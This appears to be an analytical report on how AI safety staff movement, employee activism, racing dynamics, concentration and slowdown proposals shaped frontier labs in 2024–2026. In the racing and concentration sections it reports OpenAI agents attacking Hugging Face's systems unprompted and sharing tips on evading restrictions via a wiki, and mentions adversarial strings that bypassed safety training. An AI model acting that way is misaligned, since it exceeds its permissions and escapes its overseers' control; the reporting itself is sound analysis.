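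Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, said in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of very advanced AI and only about 16 remained. Ordinary turnover doesn't easily explain that drop. SignalFire found that about a third of OpenAI's recruits left within two years, which would mean about five departures a year from a group of 30. But Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his figures depend on whose work counts as safety.

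Sam Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. The company moved the team's remaining members into other research groups and set up a board committee on safety. A smaller or scattered staff doesn't prove that OpenAI tested its next models less well, and nobody outside the company had the records needed to check.

Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar research the same month he left OpenAI, so the industry as a whole may have lost very little expertise. This is less reassuring if the worst accidents are most likely at the least careful lab, because if safety researchers all move to the lab they trust most, the others will have fewer people to object.

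Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, drew far more attention than Leike's had in 2024. He wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reports that his thread soon had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's thread.

Coxon's departure is a poor example of a company losing its safety staff, however. He worked on pre-training, which makes models more capable, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, he had no financial reason to exaggerate the importance of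 its technology, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

Neither company commented immediately, but senior people at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent AI. Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". They therefore disagreed mainly about how to respond to the danger, and Coxon's departure matters more for what he said about the labs than for the loss of his skills.

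David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch and that AI companies should be as careful as nuclear power plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

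Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years. Fast growth could explain this even without many departures. If the whole company had grown by 97 percent a year, the rate that Zeki found for its research and engineering staff, the share of employees with at least that much experience would be at most

1 / 1.97³·⁵ ≈ 9%

In a company this new, one person may remember why a past launch went wrong, but most of their colleagues weren't there. Good written records could replace some of that memory, and Robinson's job was to write them.

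His essay can't have prompted OpenAI's most visible act of caution that autumn, which was to delay a model over safety concerns. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports the delay, but the press was already discussing it on September 29, four days before the essay appeared. He may have argued for caution inside the company before then.

### Pressure from inside

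Employees have the most influence when a company can't easily replace them. An OpenAI investor interviewed for *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) said that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. But researchers who are hard to replace can also use their influence to push for faster releases or more chips for their own projects, so it helps safety only if enough of them care about safety.

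Employees had their clearest success in gaining more freedom to speak. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Within days, Altman apologized. OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares, dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. The link between the employees' demand and the change is unusually strong, because the demand was specific and OpenAI acted soon after the story appeared. Press coverage may have mattered as much as the employees' protests, though, and the change let staff criticize safety testing more freely but did not alter the tests.

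The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up contracts that forbid criticism of risks, support open criticism, let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and outside experts, and protect people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline. A 2025 California law protects some AI employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. This resembles part of what the letter requested, but lawmakers had other reasons to act, and no study has isolated the letter's influence.

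The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had far more support. It asked the U.S. government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the number of signers later reached 1,171. They were still a minority of staff at these companies, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by November.

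Company leaders signed the letter too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) used the letter's phrase for a plan to slow the improvement of AI models, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The essay followed the letter and came out within days of Coxon's resignation, but Amodei gave two other reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without instructions to do so. The letter gave executives a common phrase and showed them that rivals' staff felt the same way, but its effect on their decisions is unknown.

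Staff may also have influenced OpenAI's political positions. According to Curi, some researchers publicly attacked a political group that supports the AI industry, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, canceled a further $25 million donation to it. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and employees say they helped bring this about. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's positions depend mainly on how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and now wanted to shape rules they could no longer prevent. The canceled donation is the strongest evidence of staff influence, because researchers had objected to that particular group, but the cancellation also came during the backlash.

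Companies will accept only so much dissent. On October 1, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny describes them as safety researchers and says TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. OpenAI may have had good reason to fire them, since leaks can expose security weaknesses. But colleagues who can't see the evidence may become more reluctant to raise concerns.

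Several Google employees publicly said that they had resigned over an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Axios doesn't link the resignations to any change in the deal. Google's staff had more success in 2018, when about 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in February 2025. Staff pressure can win a commitment that the company later abandons, perhaps after many of the people who demanded it have left.

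### Pressure through recruitment

Job candidates can put pressure on companies whose offers they reject. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people chose Anthropic because of some "responsible or positive practice". When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. He says that other companies then become much more interested in it "almost without fail".

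Anthropic's CEO made a similar claim at a conference in 2024, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). He said that after about five such messages, the other company gets sick of hearing them and soon has a team doing the same thing. This is plausible, because a company that keeps losing candidates for the same reason has a commercial motive to respond, even if its managers don't care about safety.

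Independent evidence is scarce. Amodei names no company in either version, and no rival has published records of rejected job offers or said that such rejections changed its policy. The OpenAI investor who spoke to Curi saw a link between safety and hiring, but was anonymous and gave no example.

Interpretability is one practice that outsiders can partly check. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it had attracted people to Anthropic and that other companies had then started to do more of it. OpenAI can't have begun its interpretability research for this reason, because Olah led it there before Anthropic existed. This explanation is more plausible for Google DeepMind, but Nanda, who led a team there, had worked at Anthropic and may have brought the idea himself. Both labs could also read Anthropic's papers.

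Sales can push a company away from a safety practice even when recruitment pushes it toward the practice because researchers like it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had lost Anthropic money or time but made AI safer. One was to set strict limits on biological questions. He said that rivals sometimes use those limits as a selling point for their own models. Some rivals therefore tried to win customers over the limits instead of copying them.

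Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic's response to a backlash over a leaked AI safety bill and thought the company was still avoiding the main issue. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the criticism better but defended its record. The exchange matters for recruitment because candidates can only reward a company for practices they know about. If its reputation for safety is better than its conduct, they will reward the reputation, and rivals will learn to copy the reputation.

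Pay is the main rival explanation for Anthropic's success in hiring, since its shares have made many employees rich. After Amodei's request, a candidate who likes both the shares and the safety work will tell the losing company only about the safety work. The company can't know from that message whether more safety research would have changed the decision.

The Anthropic employees who turned down Meta in 2025 kept their shares, so their refusals don't establish that safety decided the choice either. A candidate who accepted an offer that everyone expected at the time to be worth less in total would be better evidence.

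### Should safety-minded researchers leave?

If staff have so much influence, those who worry about AI have to decide where to use it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) that they should leave. He says safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He thinks no company or country is prepared to build AI safely, so he rejects the argument that a careful lab must get there first.

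He also admits that for years he told himself the catastrophic risks were remote and that others would solve them, because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He suspects that researchers at the labs may now be doing the same. Coxon had told Time that many colleagues accepted the race as inevitable and focused on making their own part as safe as possible.

People who leave the labs could work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit Bengio founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. This alternative makes leaving more practical, but it also gives Bengio an interest in advising people to leave, since LawZero needs the same scarce people as the labs. The sum is large for a nonprofit, but it would have covered only about two days of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

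The best reason to stay, which Bengio grants, is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. They can study a model before release and may persuade a manager to delay it. If they leave, the company will probably replace them, perhaps with people who worry less. Amodei similarly believes that a leading lab can do more than a trailing one to raise its rivals' standards, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic despite his own estimate of the danger.

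Robinson's career partly supports both sides. He could hardly have worked on the reports for 12 launches from outside OpenAI, but after three and a half years inside the company, he still thought it was far too careless.

The effect of leaving an AI company depends on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable adds to the speed that Bengio fears, and leaving removes that contribution until the company finds a replacement. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities may slow a release, so their leaving could make things worse. But tests can also reassure customers and regulators enough for a release to go ahead. The strongest disagreement is therefore over whether safety teams change what a company does or mostly make its existing plans easier to carry out.

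Resigning can also publicize safety concerns, and Coxon reached more people that way than he could have by raising his concerns at work. But colleagues who publicly agreed with him without quitting made his account more credible, since they still had jobs to lose. Coxon urged lab researchers to consider calling for different conditions, which they can do without resigning. A few prominent departures and many critics who stay might together achieve more than either alone, although nobody has tested this.

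### What a good study would measure

None of these cases shows cause and effect as clearly as the studies of non-compete laws do. OpenAI's exit terms come closest, because the company changed a rule within days of a public complaint about it. Most of the others coincided with press coverage, government pressure and AI accidents.

A better study would start with a measure of safety practice, such as the number of days a company tests each model before release, the share of promised tests it completes, or the number of serious faults that outsiders find after its own staff have missed them. To estimate the effect of hiring an experienced safety researcher, it could compare the company with others that made no such hire:

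effect = (hiring company's change) − (average change at the other companies)

Suppose the hiring company increases its testing from 20 days to 35, while the others increase theirs from 20 to 30. The estimated effect of hiring is 15 − 10, or 5 days. The other 10 days reflect changes that affected every lab, such as new laws.

However, a company that has already decided to test more will recruit testers, and the calculation would wrongly credit them with the increase. The waiting periods that Google DeepMind reportedly imposes on some departing researchers could help show whether new staff caused a change. If methods repeatedly appear at the new employer only after such researchers arrive, the researchers probably brought them. If the methods usually appear during the wait, the company was probably copying published work or had already decided to change.

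Anthropic's stock-market listing could provide a similar comparison for staff departures, because it suddenly made some employees rich enough to leave. Researchers could check whether teams whose members could sell many shares lost more people, and then completed fewer safety checks, than otherwise similar teams whose members could sell few. They would have to account for length of service, because long-serving staff usually hold more shares.

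Economists could study recruitment using Scott Stern's method of comparing several job offers made to the same person. If candidates regularly accept less money from labs with stricter safety practices, the difference in pay would show how much they value those practices. Researchers would need to ask candidates for their reasons before anyone at the new employer suggests one. Researchers would also need messages from candidates who turned down offers, and the dates of rival companies' later decisions, to see whether companies that received more complaints changed their practices sooner.

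Outside evaluators with the access that Amodei has promised could collect much of the information on testing. But there are few frontier labs, and they react to one another, so even good records may not yield a precise estimate of how staff movement affects safety practice. Studies of individual teams and model releases would provide more observations than comparisons of whole companies.

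## Whether fewer developers make AI safer

A lab that spends another month testing a model may lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't. The more rivals it has, and the closer behind they are, the more it stands to lose. With fewer developers, each would have less reason to rush, and governments would have fewer companies to inspect. But when a company has no strong rivals, fewer people can catch its mistakes or refuse its terms.

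### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about racing with simple mathematics. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how many precautions to take, and precautions slow the team down. The first team to finish either succeeds or causes a disaster for everyone.

| Symbol | Meaning |
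|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much skill matters compared with cutting corners |
| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

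Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1. Team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. Suppose first that neither knows even its own capability. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ times the reduction, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

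s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n) = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5

Both teams choose 0.5. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the formula becomes s = c / (en − e + 1), which is c / 2 here. A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.25. A still wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, A has to allow for B's response when it chooses its safety level. If A chose 0.4, its score would be 0.4, and B could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.1. B would then have almost a 10 percent chance of success, which it prefers to a victory for A that is worth nothing to it. If A chooses 0.3, B cannot win, because it could only draw level by dropping every precaution. A's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, 0.3 / 1, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. A larger lead would let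 A be more careful, so against a rival with a capability of 0.1 it could choose 0.7.

### When another team adds danger

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average risk over all possible capabilities. The table applies them to a fierce race and a mild one. In the fierce race (µ = 1, e = 1), a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by being reckless. In the mild race (µ = 5, e = 0.5), skill matters much more and the teams mind less if a rival wins.

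| What each team knows | Fierce race, 2 teams | Fierce race, 5 teams | Mild race, 2 teams | Mild race, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

In the fierce race, extra teams always increase the danger. In the mild race, they more than double it if capabilities are public, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. But extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8.

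The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know more. But once each team knows its own capability, also knowing its rivals' can reduce the risk. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. Lowering enmity either reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. In the fierce race with five ignorant teams, halving enmity cuts the risk from 80 to 60 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend trust-building, joint projects and mergers.

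These percentages illustrate a mechanism. Nobody has measured µ or e for real labs, so they can't tell us how dangerous five labs are.

### How the industry differs from the model

The model assumes that the race has one finish line. Real labs release new AI models every few months and keep overtaking one another, so a lab that falls behind can still catch up. They also don't all have the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers, short of chips and guided by government policy, are competing on other kinds of progress. The assumption could become more realistic if AI speeds up its own development so much that a short lead becomes decisive. This danger was one of the reasons Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026.

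Developers that don't win the race can also be dangerous. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and had earlier made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to swap tips on evading restrictions. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If any lab can cause an accident, each additional lab may add risk even if nobody is racing.

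Two of the model's other assumptions fit AI development poorly. It treats teams' capabilities as fixed and independent, but labs hire each other's researchers and learn from each other's AI models. It also assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, but Google has less to fear from Anthropic's success than from an unrelated rival's, because it owns part of Anthropic and rents computers to it. Enmity between American and Chinese developers is probably higher.

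The model's most important assumption is that a team can make its AI completely safe by taking enough time. In the model, a lone team would gain nothing by skimping on safety, so it would choose complete safety and the risk would be zero. Real developers don't know how to guarantee safety. A monopolist in no hurry could still make an honest mistake, and the model leaves out everything that might help the monopolist notice it.

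### What outsiders can check

Outsiders already have trouble examining leading models. Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 80 came without their training code, so other researchers can't repeat the training to trace a fault. Chesterman and Loy warn that universities find it increasingly hard to question or reproduce the systems their own research relies on.

The strongest models may not be publicly available. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from misuse, but it also means that only the company's staff and people it chooses to admit can test the model.

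More competition wouldn't necessarily make labs more open. OpenAI gave competition as one of its reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy also doesn't bring the benefit that ignorance of rivals' capabilities has in the racing model, because public tests show roughly how capable each lab's released models are. Labs still keep secret how they trained those models and how carefully they checked them.

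A few companies may also study too narrow a range of dangers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. It examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. They gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, and there were large gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

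Papers are an incomplete record, since a company may study how its chatbot affects users and never publish the results. That is much of the problem, because the company has records of how people use its product and university researchers usually don't. Giving them access to those records would widen the research even if the number of labs stayed the same.

### Shared flaws and unchecked power

If many organizations depend on one model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once. This happened with security software in July 2024, when one faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

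Suppose each developer's model has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. If everyone uses the same developer, there is a 2 percent chance that everyone is hit together. With five independent developers of equal size, the chance that all fail in the same year is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. But the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

On average, 2 percent of customers are affected whether there is one developer or several. If a failure harms only the developer's own customers, several developers are better, because hospitals or banks that still have a working model can help the rest. If one failure could harm everyone, as a dangerous enough group of runaway agents might, one developer is better. Much of the disagreement about concentration arises because people have different kinds of accident in mind.

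The calculation also assumes that developers' failures are independent, which is only partly true. In 2023, researchers led by Andy Zou found strings of text that made small open-weight models ignore their safety training. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's and Google's models, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. So customers gained some protection from having several developers, though less than they would have if the failures were independent.

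The effect on power is harder to calculate. Customers who dislike one lab's prices or rules can go to another, and so can employees. A sole developer wouldn't risk losing them to a rival, and a government that relied on its models might hesitate to punish it. Even today, a lab can learn things that nobody else knows. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Anthropic disclosed the discovery, and experts said the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. A less scrupulous company could have kept such a finding secret. Rivals offer some protection against this, because one of them may soon make the same discovery and publish it.

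### The calls to slow down

Events in 2026 partly tested the racing argument. On September 12, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Getting such a response from a hundred companies would have been much harder, so this is some evidence that a concentrated industry can coordinate quickly, at least in public statements.

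Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which gives paying customers less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide. They don't object to companies asking the government for rules or for an antitrust exemption. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since executives can publicly express the same opinion without breaking the law.

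Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that the work didn't need to wait for one. Some senators had tried to provide an exemption, but the Trump administration was hostile, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* that the FTC's chairman doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

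Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. They disagreed mainly about whether existing law was enough or whether the agencies should also publish guidance. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its opinion of a plan before they carry it out. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't name the experts or present them as a representative sample.

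Another contributor cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A deal between labs to develop models more slowly could fail for the same reason. Sharing test methods or accident reports carries much less legal risk. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. So the law allows a good deal of cooperation, but perhaps not an agreement to slow development, which would do the most to end a race.

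Laws can impose requirements that private deals can't. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, a limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which labs would have to prove their safeguards work before each further step.

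Little of this was binding by early December. The labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but Congress had passed no new law. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The small number of labs made it easy to agree that the race was dangerous, but it didn't make any of them slow down as much as Amodei wants the law to require.

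### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Risk assessments and audits are largely fixed costs. He argued that a big lab with one family of models can absorb them, but that they don't work for the many small custom models businesses now build. In September he had urged the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather let people sue over harmful products than make developers seek approval.

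Fixed compliance costs do fall harder on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, but twice the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales. Rules that apply only to frontier labs would avoid this, so it matters where the threshold is set. In October, Sacks complained about a draft bill that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. He said Anthropic had written it and thought it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

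An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would need about 7 million hours to do that many operations. At an assumed $3 an hour, the training run would cost $21 million, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute and related infrastructure every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. A well-funded start-up could already exceed that threshold, and more will as chips improve. A threshold that rises with the size of the largest models would answer much of the objection. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

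Rules that drive out small companies would not do much to slow the race either. In the racing model with public capabilities, the leader's caution depends on the team just behind it, and OpenAI's closest competitors aren't start-ups with $10 million in sales. Badly drafted rules could therefore bring the disadvantages of concentration without making the leading labs more cautious. None of this shows what Amodei's motives are, since a law can be good for both Anthropic's business and safety.

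### Chinese developers outside the agreement

An American law or agreement wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States couldn't have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China. Amodei has proposed less than a moratorium. He wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking some coordination with China.

The racing model suggests that a partial agreement can still help, and that how much it helps depends on how far the leader is ahead of the developers who stay out. Suppose two American labs have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a Chinese lab has 0.6, and e = 1. If all three race, the leader is only 0.1 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.1. If the two American labs stop racing each other, the leader's closest rival is the Chinese lab, 0.3 behind, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.3.

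That lead won't stay the same if only one side slows down. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. If American labs cut their speed to a fraction r of what it was and Chinese labs kept going at the old speed, the gap would close after

3 months / (1 − r)

At half speed, that is six months. But tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that some Chinese progress comes from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or training on the answers of American models. If a share d of Chinese progress depends on American progress, Chinese labs slow down too, and the gap closes after 3 / [(1 − r)(1 − d)] months. At half speed and with d at one half, that is a year. Nobody knows the share, and it would fall if Chinese labs found other ways to make the same progress.

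*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the number of months China lags behind matters less than the American advantage in AI compute, which is about ninefold. As AI takes over more of the research, extra compute would do the work of extra researchers. The article also considers what could undermine this argument. For example, export controls could fail, or China could pool its chips when American companies can't pool theirs. Being unable to pool chips is a real weakness for a country with several competing labs, since no single lab has the whole ninefold advantage.

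A wider agreement would avoid some of these problems, but its terms would be hard to agree on. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times saw both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China. Amodei gives them some grounds for that view by favoring safety talks while keeping limits on chips. Those limits also protect the lead that would let American labs slow down, so he can't easily give them up in exchange for talks.

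### One careful leader

If racing is the problem, perhaps the best researchers should all join one well-governed lab so that it gets far ahead. OpenAI's 2018 charter included a promise along these lines. OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AI that could do most human work.

In the two-team example, such a move would make the world safer. If researchers moving from team B to team A lowered B's capability from 0.5 to 0.4 and raised A's from 0.8 to 0.9, A's lead would grow from 0.3 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 50 percent. Amodei instead argues that leading is worthwhile because it gives the leader influence over rivals' safety practices.

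The plan has little historical support. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's dominance of AI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI. Both groups hoped to be more careful than the company that worried them, and each added another strong competitor. Researchers who disagree about which lab is the responsible one won't all move to the same place, and the labs that cautious people leave will have fewer internal critics.

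A leader also has to choose caution over a bigger lead. Anthropic, a leading lab, gave up some speed when it decided to delay a training run, but a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of whether a company with public shareholders would slow down for a year.

Good governance at the start may not last. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. The board had the formal power to remove him, but OpenAI needed its staff. Competition for researchers had weakened the board's ability to keep OpenAI to its mission. A sole developer's employees could not threaten to join a competitor, either to reverse a board's decision or to object to recklessness.
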